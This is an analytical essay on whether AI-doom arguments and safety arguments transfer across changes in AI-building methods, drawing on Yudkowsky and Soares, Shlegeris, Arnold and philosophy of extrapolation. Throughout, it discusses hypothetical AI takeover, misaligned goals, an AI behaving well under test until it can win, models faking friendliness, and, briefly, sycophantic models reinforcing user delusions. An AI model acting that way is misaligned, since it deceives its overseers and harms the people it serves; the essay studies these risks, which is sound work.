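# How Similar Must a Future AI-Building Method Be to Current Practice for Safety Arguments to Transfer?

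## The danger argument and its condition about current techniques

Several companies want to build superintelligence, which is AI much more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some researchers argue that if these companies build it with roughly today's methods, the result will be a catastrophe, most likely human extinction. The best-known statement of this view is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the dangers of advanced AI for about two decades.

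The argument covers only AI that developers build with roughly today's methods, and those methods change every year. It can't be applied to a different method unless someone shows that the same reasoning holds there. So a person could accept everything Yudkowsky and Soares write and still not know what to expect from a system that a lab builds a few years from now with modified methods.

The scope of the danger argument depends on how much a method can differ from current techniques and still meet the argument's condition. A lab might keep its network design but use a hundred times more computing power, complete five years' worth of research in one year, let AI systems do the research, or drop the present design altogether. If the argument covers only close copies of today's methods, it could stop applying to a lab that makes a fairly modest redesign. A version that covers almost any method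 would still apply after such a redesign, but its premises would have to hold for almost any method, which makes them harder to defend.

An argument of this kind is a danger argument, and the clause that limits it to certain methods is its scope condition. An argument or finding about one method transfers to another if it still holds for the second. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or humanity intend.

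### How developers build a leading model in 2026

Most leading models are large language models (LLMs), a kind of neural network. A neural network is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Its architecture is the function's design, including its parts and how information flows between them. Nearly all leading models use some version of the transformer, an architecture from 2017 that lets the model use every earlier piece of a text when it predicts what comes next. Engineers choose the architecture but not the weights, which start out as random numbers.

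Training sets a model's weights, and it begins with pretraining. The University of Illinois course page on language models describes the task as predicting the next word of an incomplete text, with roughly all the text on the internet as training material. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a program measures how far off it was. An algorithm called gradient descent then calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly. Repeating this cycle over trillions of words takes months. Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that nobody can tell how the finished model will behave by reading its weights, whereas engineers can go through the logic of traditional software line by line.

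The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, something scores the attempts, and the algorithm changes the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score may come from human raters, another model, or an automatic check, such as a test that a piece of code must pass. This stage turns a predictor of text into an assistant or an agent. Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, could still describe the state of the art as pretraining plus small amounts of reinforcement learning. Developers have since put far more into reinforcement learning, so "current techniques" already refers to a somewhat different mix of methods than it did three years ago.

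Developers also spend computing power when a model is in use. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, a page of their book's online supplement, that models now produce long chains of reasoning, then review and extend them. This is their answer to an older objection that LLMs think in a single pass and cannot reason at length. A model can therefore do better on a hard problem when it has longer to work, even with the same weights.

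Outsiders often cannot tell how much the method used to build a new model differs from the last one, because companies do not typically publish how they train their most capable models. For that reason, Yudkowsky and Soares chose Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as the model to describe in detail in *A Full Description of an LLM*.

Compute is the number of calculations used to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitoring runs from 10²² FLOP upward. For comparison, they estimate that the open models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B were trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They also point out that capability can still rise under a fixed compute limit, because better algorithms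 and data get more out of the same number of operations.

Effective compute corrects for better algorithms. If a developer spends C operations, and an older reference method would have needed k times as many for the same result, then

effective compute = k × C.

If a lab uses ten times as much compute as before and its new algorithm is four times as efficient, its effective compute rises fortyfold. This measure is useful for forecasting, but it makes a scope condition hard to apply because it combines hardware growth with algorithmic change. The same fortyfold rise could come from running unchanged code on a larger cluster of chips, which leaves the technique the same, or from running new algorithms on the same cluster, which may change it.

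### The thesis and its two conditions

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training for success at difficult tasks produces systems that behave as if they want things. They say developers cannot choose what those things are, because developers only select for good behaviour during training and do not understand the mechanisms that produce it. They conclude that a superintelligence with goals nobody chose would have little use for people, and that people could not stop it.

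Their thesis, in the sentence that Kraus quotes, is that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", based on "anything remotely like the present ...". This limits the thesis in two ways, by the methods developers use and by what they know about AI.

In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish knowledge of the process that grows an AI from knowledge of the AI it produces. Engineers know a great deal about the process, since the training code is readable and years of experiments have taught them many tricks for making models more capable. They know very little about the resulting AI. By this distinction, another hundred training tricks would barely change the field's understanding, while an explanation of why a given set of weights leads to a given decision would improve it.

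Either condition can hold without the other. Yudkowsky and Soares note in *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI* that past progress has not required much understanding of intelligence, and natural selection produced human intelligence with no understanding. So techniques could change a great deal without any gain in understanding. In principle, researchers could also keep training transformers by gradient descent but learn to interpret the weights.

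It then matters whether a system has to meet both conditions or only one. The wording of the book suggests both. MIRI's *The Problem*, an introduction from the same year, has a different connective: extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's "current technical understanding or methods". Take a new architecture that a lab finds by trial and error and understands no better than the old one. If the architecture is different enough to count as a new technique, the book's sentence does not cover it. MIRI's sentence, on its most natural reading, does. (The two also differ in strength. The book has a flat "will die", while MIRI's research leadership puts extinction at upward of 90% if governments do not step in aggressively and soon.)

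Yudkowsky and Soares probably intend the wider reading. Their supplement says that the book is a warning about superintelligence, not about LLMs in particular, and that they discuss LLMs because LLMs are what currently works. They expect the field to develop new architectures. By one reader's summary of the dispute in the comments on Pope's post, Yudkowsky doubted in 2023 that existing approaches would scale to human-level AI. If so, he had little reason to write a warning that would stop applying once someone replaced the transformer. He and Soares take "current techniques" to mean that developers grow AIs instead of crafting them, which covers far more than one architecture.

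Some methods fall outside even the wide version. MIRI expects that developers could, in principle, build AI whose goals they could shape precisely and whose behaviour they could predict. It treats these methods as a long-term hope, out of reach for near-term systems.

The difference between the narrow and the wide reading matters in practice because serious researchers are trying to replace the current design. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, who denies that scaling LLMs will reach human-level AI, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who says the field is back in an "age of research". Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, doubts that frontier labs will risk a new approach while scaling the old one still produces results. If he is right, the narrow reading may be enough for some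 years.

A scope condition need not be about technique. *Keep The Future Human* claims that people will lose control of AI "on our present course", partly because of the nature of the technology and partly because of the context in which companies develop it. A treaty could change that course without changing how AI is trained. Conditions are also easy to drop in summary. The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, summarizes the book's claim as saying that companies are trying to build AI smarter than humans at everything, and that if they succeed, life on Earth ends. This leaves out the book's two conditions, that the AI is built with something like current techniques and something like the present understanding of AI.

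### Earlier forms of the condition

The danger argument is older than the techniques its proponents now tie it to. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* dates the basic story mostly to mailing lists, white papers and blogs between 2005 and 2008, a decade before the transformer. The argument had a different scope condition then. Goertzel, in *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, could not find a clear written argument from the Singularity Institute, as MIRI then called itself, so he put one together from its members' writings. In his version, the danger applies to any advanced general AI "without a provably Friendly architecture", meaning one without a proof that it will stay on humanity's side. This condition is much broader than one about current techniques, because it covers any new design that lacks such a proof, however little the design resembles existing systems.

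Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, drew the boundary differently in 2016. He asked what would happen if developers reached artificial general intelligence (AGI) without any qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works, mostly by running known learning methods with more computing power. He called this "prosaic AGI". It would be able to replicate human behaviour, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. Christiano thought there was a better than 10% chance that such a system would be built, and that nobody would know how to align it. He thought that having the system might make researchers several times more efficient, but would not show them how to proceed if they had no idea beforehand.

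He expected lessons about prosaic AGI to remain useful even if AGI required a new idea, because people would probably still build it with many of the same techniques. He also thought that alignment proposals depended only weakly on details such as the architecture or the optimisation strategy, so researchers need not wait to learn them. His conclusion was much milder than MIRI's, since he guessed that things would probably turn out all right, though with an unreasonably high chance that they would not. He knew that some at MIRI considered aligning prosaic AGI infeasible, and replied that it is very hard to show that a problem can't be solved, because that means ruling out every possible solution.

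By 2022 Yudkowsky was arguing that AGI would not be survivable on anything resembling "the current pathway", or on any other pathway that people could easily jump to, even one unlike today's methods. He did not claim that alignment was impossible in principle. He thought that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that really work. But he did not believe anyone would find those ideas in time, and he thought there would be no second attempt if the first dangerous system went wrong.

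He also did not claim the same scope for all his reasons. He tied some explicitly to the current way of optimising networks, such as the lack of a general method for putting a chosen goal inside one. Another reason was that developers must do their alignment work on systems too weak to kill them, and that work must still hold in systems strong enough to do so. He said some version of this problem should arise under any paradigm. If the reasons differ in scope, a change of method could invalidate some and not others.

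### From the limited thesis to the unlimited one

In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Shlegeris (2025) insists most strongly on the condition about current techniques. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, thinks the book's first two parts are the best explanation of the basic case for a general audience. But he objects that Yudkowsky and Soares often state their thesis with the condition and also frequently state or imply it without. He has a good deal of sympathy for the limited version. The unlimited version, that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, does not follow from it. He sees two ways to get from the limited version to the unlimited one.

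Both start from the premise that if anyone built superintelligence with current techniques, in a world that looked like today's, everyone would die.

- The same-world argument adds a forecast: superintelligence will in fact arrive in a world very similar to today's. That might be so because it arrives very soon, or because weaker AI has hardly any effect on the world beforehand.
- The no-difference argument concedes that the world may have changed a lot by then. Decades may have gone by, fairly powerful AI may have been around for a while, and researchers may be far more practised at getting AI systems to do things. It adds that these differences do not matter for the outcome.

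He calls the two added steps "tricky hypothesis 1" and "tricky hypothesis 2"; the names used here are not his. He made the same-world argument himself until he began to change his mind about how abruptly AI would advance. He does not think Yudkowsky and Soares are making it now, since they take no position on dates and do not want to claim that weaker AI will be unimportant. That leaves the no-difference argument. He thinks its extra step is false and finds almost nothing in the book to support it. He pictures researchers just before superintelligence having much stronger AI than today's to work with, and long experience of AI systems doing unintended things with noticeably bad results. In this picture, each stage along the way offers chances to reduce the risk.

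Shlegeris's premise is a little narrower than the thesis he is criticising. The book's sentence has two conditions, one about techniques and one about understanding, and he adds a third, "in a world that looked like today's". Researchers' greater experience arguably falls under the understanding condition, but a frightened public or a large supply of capable AI assistants falls under neither. If a company built superintelligence with familiar techniques and poor understanding in a world quite unlike today's, the book's sentence, taken literally, would still imply that everyone dies. The limited thesis already includes part of the no-difference hypothesis, which may be why Yudkowsky and Soares did not see the gap between them as Shlegeris does.

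A line of arithmetic shows what each bridge has to carry. Let p be the probability that superintelligence arrives under conditions like today's, a the probability of catastrophe if it does, and b the probability of catastrophe if it arrives under other conditions. Then

probability of catastrophe = p × a + (1 − p) × b.

The same-world argument puts p close to 1, so b hardly matters, while the no-difference argument puts b close to a, so p hardly matters. A reader who grants the limited thesis almost entirely, with a at 0.95, but thinks p is 0.5 and b is 0.3, puts the overall probability of doom at about 0.63. This invented example illustrates how someone can accept the limited thesis, reject near-certain doom, and remain extremely worried. Shlegeris is in roughly that position. He would endorse the weaker claim that survival is unclear, that no reason for hope is airtight, and that developers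 are not on track to justified confidence in their systems.

Commenters on Shlegeris's post defended both hypotheses. One argued that the world will not have had time to change enough if nobody can stop superintelligence from appearing as soon as it is technically possible. Another noted that by 2025 models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad without large economic effects, which made a run-up to superintelligence with little economic change look likelier than it had four years earlier. In defence of the no-difference hypothesis, one commenter expected the years of powerful but not superintelligent AI to make matters worse by building up economic momentum that is hard to halt. This position is easier to defend than the hypothesis as Shlegeris words it, because the conclusion holds even if the differences matter a great deal, as long as they do not help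 enough.

Shlegeris has a reservation about the limited thesis too. He finds the arguments that AIs will have badly wrong goals and conspire against people much stronger for wildly superhuman systems than for barely superintelligent ones. So a danger argument may not transfer between two systems that are built by the same method and differ only in ability.

### Arguments that a system is safe

A reassurance argument is an argument that a system is safe enough, usually based on tests of that system or an earlier one. It depends on transfer as much as a danger argument does, because developers test the models they have, under conditions they can arrange, but want to draw conclusions about a later model or a riskier setting.

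*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes a scenario in which developers direct AI agents to prevent a takeover and leave them free to do whatever they want, including take over themselves. To trust these agents, developers need the habit of following instructions to carry over from training, where the agents could do little, to a setting where they can do nearly anything. The post calls this an extreme shift and judges it at least plausible that today's ordinary alignment training would survive it. That judgment assumes the method for building AI stays the same. If the method changes too, the safety argument needs further support. In the comments on Pope's post, the same reader concludes that alignment techniques developed for current machine learning will not help if AGI comes from something different.

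A change of method can therefore weaken both the danger argument and the argument for safety. If a lab replaces the transformer with a design that no one has studied, some premises of the danger argument may no longer apply to the new system, and the safety record of the lab's previous models may not apply either. The lab cannot treat the weakening of the danger argument as evidence that the new system is safe.

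Yudkowsky and Soares think reassurance arguments fail even when the method stays the same. They argue in their online resources that an AI that developers can safely test operates in a different regime from one that could kill everyone, and that relying on the tests is like expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it worked on Earth. Kraus replies that they never explain why the two regimes should be so sharply separated. If ability rises gradually, each generation goes only slightly beyond the range tested on the last, and a step-by-step approach might keep working. A sudden jump past some threshold would rule out that approach, but he considers such a jump far from certain.

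## Judging similarity by the premises of the argument

For the danger argument, whether a future method counts as "anything remotely like current techniques" depends on whether it keeps the features that the argument's premises need. Overall resemblance is not a useful test, because any two ways of building AI are alike in countless respects and different in countless others, so someone has to choose which respects count. The argument applies to a method with an unfamiliar design if it keeps those features, but not to one that has lost them, even if most of its code is the same as today's.

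### Any two methods are alike in some respect

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the general case against overall similarity in "Seven Strictures on Similarity", an essay from the early 1970s. He points out that if two things are similar whenever they share at least one property, then everything is similar to everything, and if they have to share all their properties, then no two things are ever similar.

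Counting shared properties also fails. If properties are counted as Goodman defines them, a transformer shares as many with a teapot as with next year's transformer. Goodman treats a property as a class of things, so being red is just belonging to the class of red things. Suppose the universe contains n things. A class that contains both a and b may or may not contain each of the other n − 2 things, so a and b share 2ⁿ⁻² properties. This number is the same for any two things.

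Goodman argues that even if we count only the important properties, which ones are important depends on who is comparing and why. At an airport check-in desk, a bystander may notice the shape and colour of the bags, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passenger about where they are going. Psychologists have since defined precise measures of similarity, which weigh the features two things share against those they don't, so the notion is less hopeless than Goodman made it sound. But the weights still vary with the purpose of the comparison. An engineer who wonders whether old software will run on a new model needs different weights from someone who wonders whether the model will try to take over.

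Once someone has said in what respect two things are alike, the word "similar" adds nothing. If two methods are said to be similar in that both use gradient descent, this means only that both use gradient descent. Goodman compares "is similar to" to a blank that people have to fill in each time. The phrase "like current techniques" has to be filled in the same way.

He makes the same complaint about prediction. The future will certainly resemble the past in some way, but many curves fit any set of data points, and each puts the next point in a different place. A pessimist can predict that nobody will understand the next AI system, an optimist can predict that it will mostly do what people ask, and both would be extending a real pattern from earlier systems.

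Another of his examples uses three discs, one half red and half blue, one half blue and half yellow, and one half yellow and half red. Any two discs share a colour, but no colour appears on all three. Similarly, each AI method in a series could keep much of the previous one without any important feature lasting through the whole series. So a lab can't show that an old argument still applies just by pointing out that every step was small.

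### Extrapolating from rats to people

Biologists face this problem whenever they test a chemical on animals. The philosopher of science Daniel Steel wrote *Across the Boundaries* about when such inferences work. Trott reviews the book in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, with research on language models in mind.

The crudest policy Steel considers is to assume that a finding carries over unless there is a specific reason to think it doesn't. Trott points out that this makes extrapolation easiest for people who know little about a system, because they know of few ways it differs from others. A lab that had no idea how its new architecture worked would have the fewest specific reasons to doubt that its old safety test results carried over.

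A stricter policy is to ask for evidence that the same mechanisms operate in both cases. This raises a problem that Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. To show that rats are a good guide to people, it seems that one must already know how the chemical affects people, which would make the rat study unnecessary. The problem is especially serious for superintelligence, because nobody can study one before it exists and, if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, nobody will be able to study a hostile one afterwards.

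Steel's solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers break the causal process into stages and compare only those where a difference is likely and would change the answer. They prefer to compare late stages when possible, because differences in earlier stages will often show up there too.

His main case is aflatoxins, poisons that some moulds produce. They cause cancer in rats, but researchers did not find that effect in mice. People who consume them have higher rates of cancer, but this is only a correlation, and a controlled trial would be unethical. The question is therefore whether people are more like rats or mice in this respect.

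Researchers compared how the three species process the poison. The first phase of metabolism is much the same in all of them, but in the second phase mice detoxify the poison very effectively, while rats and people do not. In rat liver cells, a product of the poison binds to DNA, and the cells then show unusually many mutations of one specific kind, which also appears in human cells in the laboratory. So the rat was a better guide to people than the mouse was, and researchers could find that out without knowing the whole human process. Overall similarity would have grouped the three species wrongly, because a rat is much more like a mouse than like a person by almost any everyday standard.

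Trott has some reservations. The researchers compared human cells in a dish with cells in living rats, and that difference could explain part of what they saw. It is also unclear how well the method works outside biology, where mechanisms are harder to identify and systems are less stable.

AI has both of these difficulties and another of its own. Before anyone builds a superintelligence by some new method, researchers can inspect several stages of the process, such as what the training rewards, how smaller versions behave in unfamiliar situations, and whether anyone can find goals in their weights. But Steel's method works best with late stages, and researchers can't observe the last stage in advance, which is what the finished system does once it could overpower everyone.

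Steel also warns that an intervention can change the causal structure it acts on. A government irrigation project in a Malaysian village let farmers grow two rice crops a year, and at first nearly everyone gained. But with two crops, landowners had to harvest quickly, so they began to rent combine harvesters instead of hiring their poorer neighbours. Wages fell, and the landowners had less reason to keep up the feasts and harvest bonuses they had used to secure labour. An account of the village economy that was correct before the project would have been wrong a few years later. Similarly, a safety finding about AI in today's offices could stop being accurate because AI has changed the offices.

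### The transport formula

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out formally when a causal result carries over from one population to another. In *External Validity* (2014) they complain that researchers usually list threats to generalisation and seldom state the assumptions that would permit it. Explicit assumptions attract criticism, so researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". People debating AI do the same. They say that tests on weak systems might not generalise, but seldom take on the much harder task of saying exactly what would have to be true for them to do so.

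Their first example is a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment affects people of a given age in the same way in both cities, then

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

Here x is the treatment, y is the outcome and z is the age group. P stands for probabilities in Los Angeles and P\* for those in New York. do(x) means that somebody assigns the treatment, rather than just observing people who chose it. The formula takes the effect that the Los Angeles trial measured in each age group, weights it by that group's share of New York's population, and adds up the results.

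An invented example shows how this works for AI. Suppose that a model commits some fault in 1% of short tasks and 20% of long ones, and that 10% of its tasks are long. Its overall fault rate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%.

Then the developer sells the same model to customers who mostly want long projects, so that 80% of its tasks are long. The rate becomes

0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 20% = 16.2%.

The fault is now more than five times as common, although the model hasn't changed. The overall rate of 2.9% did not transfer, but the separate rates for short and long tasks did, and the developer could have used them to predict the new overall rate.

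That prediction fails if the new conditions include something that nobody has tested. Suppose the new customers also set month-long tasks, so that 20% of tasks are short, 50% are long and 30% last a month. The tested tasks contribute 10.2 percentage points to the overall rate, and the month-long ones contribute 0.3 times their unknown fault rate, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 10.2% to 40.2%. More tests on short and long tasks would not narrow that range unless someone had a theory of how the fault depends on length. A developer who wants to show that a superintelligence will be safe faces a worse version of this problem, because no test so far covers an AI that really could take over.

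The prediction also fails if the mechanism changes. Suppose the developer retrains the model by a new method, and 80% of tasks are long. If the fault rate on long tasks rises from 20% to 40%, the overall rate is 32.2%. If it falls to 2%, the overall rate is 1.8%, lower than it was to begin with. The developer can't determine from the old data which of these to expect.

To track such changes, Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram of the causes and mark every mechanism that might differ between the two populations. Leaving a mechanism unmarked means assuming it is the same in both. If researchers mark every mechanism, nothing carries over and they have to start again in the new population. People who say that superintelligence will be different in every way are, in effect, marking every mechanism. This would undermine reassurance arguments that rest on today's tests, but it would undermine the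 danger argument just as much, since that also starts from facts about how training works now.

Choosing the right z is hard. In a second version of their example, the researchers don't know anyone's age and record language skill instead, which matters only because it correlates with age. If New Yorkers acquire the skill at a younger age than people in Los Angeles, then two people with equal skill will differ in age and respond differently to the treatment. Results by skill level then no longer carry over, and no one can detect the mistake from the data alone. Task length might be a similar stand-in. Perhaps the model's faults depend on how long it works without supervision, and the long tasks in the tests happened to be unsupervised. The 20% figure would then be wrong for a customer who checks on the model every hour.

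The formula also assumes that x has no effect on z. This is doubtful for AI, because a training method that makes a model better at long tasks will lead people to give it more of them. The developer would therefore have to forecast how people will use the new model instead of copying the present mix of tasks.

### What the danger argument needs from a method

The same procedure applies to the danger argument, although it is not a statistical estimate. We list the mechanisms the argument relies on and ask which of them a new method would change. The argument has roughly four premises.

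One premise is that training is opaque. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, Yudkowsky and Soares contrast language models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers could have explained exactly what every number in the program meant, because they would not have added a part without knowing what it did. Nobody can do this for a language model. One of the more impressive attempts that Yudkowsky and Soares had seen by the end of 2024 was a demonstration by Transluce, an independent research lab, on a small model that wrongly ranked 9.11 above 9.9. The researchers found that parts of the network associated with dates and Bible verses were active, suppressed them, and got the right answer. Yudkowsky applauded the work but noted that fixing the same error in a five-line program would have been trivial. This premise requires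 that an automatic process sets the system's inner workings and that nobody can tell from them what the system will aim for.

A second premise is that training leaves the AI's goals underdetermined. This requires that many different goals would lead to the same good behaviour during training, and that training does not reliably favour the one developers intended. People tend to argue about the first condition and forget the second. If a training algorithm strongly favoured simple solutions, and the intended goal were the simplest one that fitted the data, the number of other goals that fitted would not matter. Which solutions training favours depends on the algorithm, the data and the architecture, so a change of method could strengthen or weaken this premise.

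The premise of conflict with human interests depends much less on technique. Yudkowsky and Soares think the AI will most likely use up the Earth's resources in pursuit of some end of its own. This requires that taking what people need serves the AI's goals better than leaving it, and that the AI is able to take it. Neither condition depends on the AI being a neural network. Raymond Arnold, who writes online as Raemon and defends the book in *The title is reasonable*, considers the objection that an AI that cared about people even very slightly would spare them because it would lose little by doing so. He answers that the AI would lose many galaxies' worth of resources with every delay in using the Earth's resources to expand. A training method that reliably produced a little kindness would therefore break this premise only if the kindness outweighed that loss.

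The last premise is that there is no second try. Yudkowsky and Soares, quoted by a commenter on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compare the situation to choosing a colleague, Bob, as dictator of a country. Making him mock dictator of a town first would be a poor test, because he would know the townspeople could still beat him up. The premise requires an AI that has a real option of taking over for the first time, and a failure from which nobody recovers.

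A commenter in the same discussion makes almost the same point as Goodman, replying that the two situations differ but might be similar in the relevant respects, as when a machine built in America works perfectly well in Australia. The reply is fair, but this difference is hard to set aside, because a misaligned AI that can't win has a reason to behave well that it loses once it can win.

Another commenter in the *non-review* discussion thinks, like Kraus, that developers could proceed step by step. He imagines a long series of Bobs who start as interns, rise to manage teams and make visible mistakes along the way. His reassurance also applies only if later systems are scaled-up versions of present ones. He acknowledges this, saying that if superintelligence needed a completely different approach, he would expect it to arrive later and would worry less about the current approach.

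Kraus's three open questions in Lawfare are a useful check on this list: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system. The first question concerns the premises about opacity and underdetermined goals, and the third concerns the premise about a second try. The list has no premise for the second question, that the AI would win. Arnold says the book builds this into its subject, since the "it" in the title means an AI smart enough to defeat humanity with confidence. The argument therefore doesn't cover a weaker AI, however developers make it.

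Each possible change, by itself, affects the premises roughly as follows. "Holds" means only that the change gives no reason to drop the premise, though someone may still doubt it for other reasons.

| Premise | More compute | Faster research | AI systems as researchers | Better understanding | New architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque training | Holds | Holds | Depends on whether they design readable systems | Weakens or fails | Holds if training still sets the inner workings |
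| Goals underdetermined by training | Probably holds | Holds, with less time to check | Open | Fails if developers can identify and choose goals | Open, as a new design may favour different goals |
| Conflict with human interests | Holds, and matters more as ability grows | Holds | Holds | Fails only if developers can choose goals | Holds |
| No second try | Holds, and bigger jumps leave fewer warnings | Holds, with less time to learn between systems | Holds | Holds, with better odds on the one try | Holds, and old tests count for less |

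A better understanding of intelligence would weaken the argument most. It could remove the opacity and let developers choose the goals. It would even help with the need to succeed on the first try, because Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers with strong predictive theories sometimes get such things right the first time. In the book's online supplement, they answer "Probably" to the question of whether intelligence is understandable in principle. A new architecture would weaken the argument less, unless it also improved understanding or changed which goals training favours.

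If a change removes a premise, the argument no longer supports its conclusion, but the conclusion might still be true for another reason. For example, even if developers could choose a superintelligence's goals precisely, it would still be very dangerous if the wrong people chose them.

### AI that developers grow

Arnold thinks the book fairly obviously uses "current techniques" to mean AI that developers grow more than they craft, though he grants that the wording is slightly unclear and that complaining about it is fair. That description covers any technique that relies heavily on opaque training and leaves developers unable to predict, with even fair confidence, how capable their next model will be or what it will do in unusual cases.

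The online supplement supports him. Its *Resources for Chapter 2* page is headed "Grown, Not Crafted." Another page, *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?*, describes how the chatbot Grok 3 began calling itself MechaHitler in July 2025. Someone who thinks its builders told it to do so will draw different lessons than someone who knows that developers grow AI systems and have limited control over how they turn out.

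People on the other side of the argument also say that AI is grown. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, quotes his co-founder Chris Olah as saying that these systems are grown more than built, and compares the work to growing a plant or a colony of bacteria. Yet Amodei runs a company that develops them. Since he and MIRI agree that developers grow AI, their dispute must be about what follows from that.

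Arnold's criterion fits the four premises fairly well. It explicitly requires opacity, and if developers can't guess how a system will handle unusual cases, they probably don't know its goals. It rightly leaves out conflict with human interests and the lack of a second try, because these depend on the AI's goals and abilities. A successor to the transformer that a lab found by trial and error would satisfy the criterion. So would an AI without language, if gradient descent or an equally blind process produced it.

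But the criterion combines opacity with unpredictability, and a system can be unpredictable without being opaque. Deep Blue's engineers understood every part of it but could not have predicted its next move without running it. They did know its goal, which is the knowledge that matters to the danger argument. Arnold's two kinds of prediction also have different uses. A good forecast of how powerful the next model will be helps developers see when they are about to reach a dangerous level, but it doesn't reveal the model's goals. If a lab learned only to predict benchmark scores very well, the premise about underdetermined goals would still stand.

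This approach also risks circularity. The unusual case that matters most is the one in which an AI could take over. Suppose a method falls outside the book's thesis if its users can predict the AI's behaviour in that case. Then anyone with good grounds for thinking their superintelligence is safe has, by definition, stopped using anything like current techniques, and no sound safety argument could count against the thesis. The thesis would still have content, because it would assert that superintelligence without such grounds leads to death rather than only risking it. But Shlegeris and other critics dispute exactly that claim, and calling the method "grown" doesn't settle the dispute.

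Arnold's other concession concerns a reader who agrees that a safe superintelligence needs more understanding and better methods, but who doubts that Yudkowsky is right about how much more, and who expects a lot of progress anyway. Arnold thinks this reader accepts the thesis's overall thrust but disagrees about degree. Whether the argument applies to a particular new method, however, depends mostly on how much more understanding and improvement is needed.

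In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, Yudkowsky and Soares give their guess from early 2025 that interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a model mean, was between 1/50 and 1/5,000 as far along as it needed to be. If the field then advanced two-hundredfold, it would be at four times the required level by the higher estimate, but only 4% of the way there by the lower one. They add that being able to read an AI's thoughts would not by itself enable anyone to arrange them, so the thesis could still apply even after interpretability reached the required level.

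Arnold's criterion has one practical merit: developers can partly measure it. Before a training run, they could write down what they expect the model to be able to do and how they expect it to act in situations that training leaves out, then compare those predictions with the results. A lab with a long record of good predictions would have some evidence that it was moving away from current techniques, at least for models too weak to take over.

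### Evolution and animal breeding

Yudkowsky and Soares support the premise about underdetermined goals by comparing training to evolution. Natural selection optimised people for reproduction, yet people invented condoms. They argue that developers who train an AI toward one goal should likewise not expect it to want that goal. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* explains the two levels in this comparison using an AI that plays Pac-Man. An outer algorithm, probably gradient descent, repeatedly edits an inner algorithm that plays the game. In the biological case, natural selection is the outer algorithm and the brain is the inner one.

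Training and evolution have very little in common overall, but as with rats and people, that is not an objection by itself. The premise requires an outer process that selects for outward behaviour without regard to the aims that produce it, and both processes do this. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares describe both as optimisers that blindly adjust inner parameters until they get the required behaviour.

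Most of that page is about the differences, and the biggest is how much information each process can store. Natural selection had to fit its results into a genome of around 750 megabytes, and it could add only a handful of bits per generation. Gradient descent adjusts billions of numbers after every batch of text. Yudkowsky and Soares think this makes AI less likely to turn out kind. Our ancestors did better if they looked like good friends. The genome had no room for a complete guide to faking friendship, so the simple solution was for people to really be friends, but a model trained by gradient descent has plenty of room for such a guide.

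*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, an essay that criticises the book, starts from the same difference but draws the opposite conclusion. No genome contains the idea of reproductive fitness, so evolution could never have made people want it directly. A language model can explain reproductive fitness very well, and it can also represent what its developers want. Gradient descent could attach the model's motives to that representation by adjusting every weight on every example, whereas evolution depends on chance mutations.

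Both sides accept that a model can understand a goal without having it. As Yudkowsky and Soares put it, one doesn't have to become drunk to predict what drunk people will say. The disagreement is over how reliably training can give a model the goals it understands. *Selective breeding* offers some evidence that it can, such as models that recognise when a distressed user's belief is irrational and gently steer the user back to reality. It also notes that models sometimes encourage the delusion instead, because their training also rewards them for pleasing users. None of this evidence comes from evolution. The comparison with evolution shows that a blind optimiser can miss its target, but not how often gradient descent will.

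People also use evolution to argue for other conclusions, which depend on different similarities between evolution and AI training. One is that AI will make a sudden leap in ability, as humans did, and that earlier safety methods will then be inadequate. Pope replies in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the human leap had a special cause. For most of evolutionary history, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Progress became fast once people could pass substantial knowledge to their successors. AI training doesn't lose what it learns in this way, so it has no similar limit whose removal would cause a leap. If he is right, the comparison with evolution may hold for the goals an AI acquires but not for how quickly its abilities grow.

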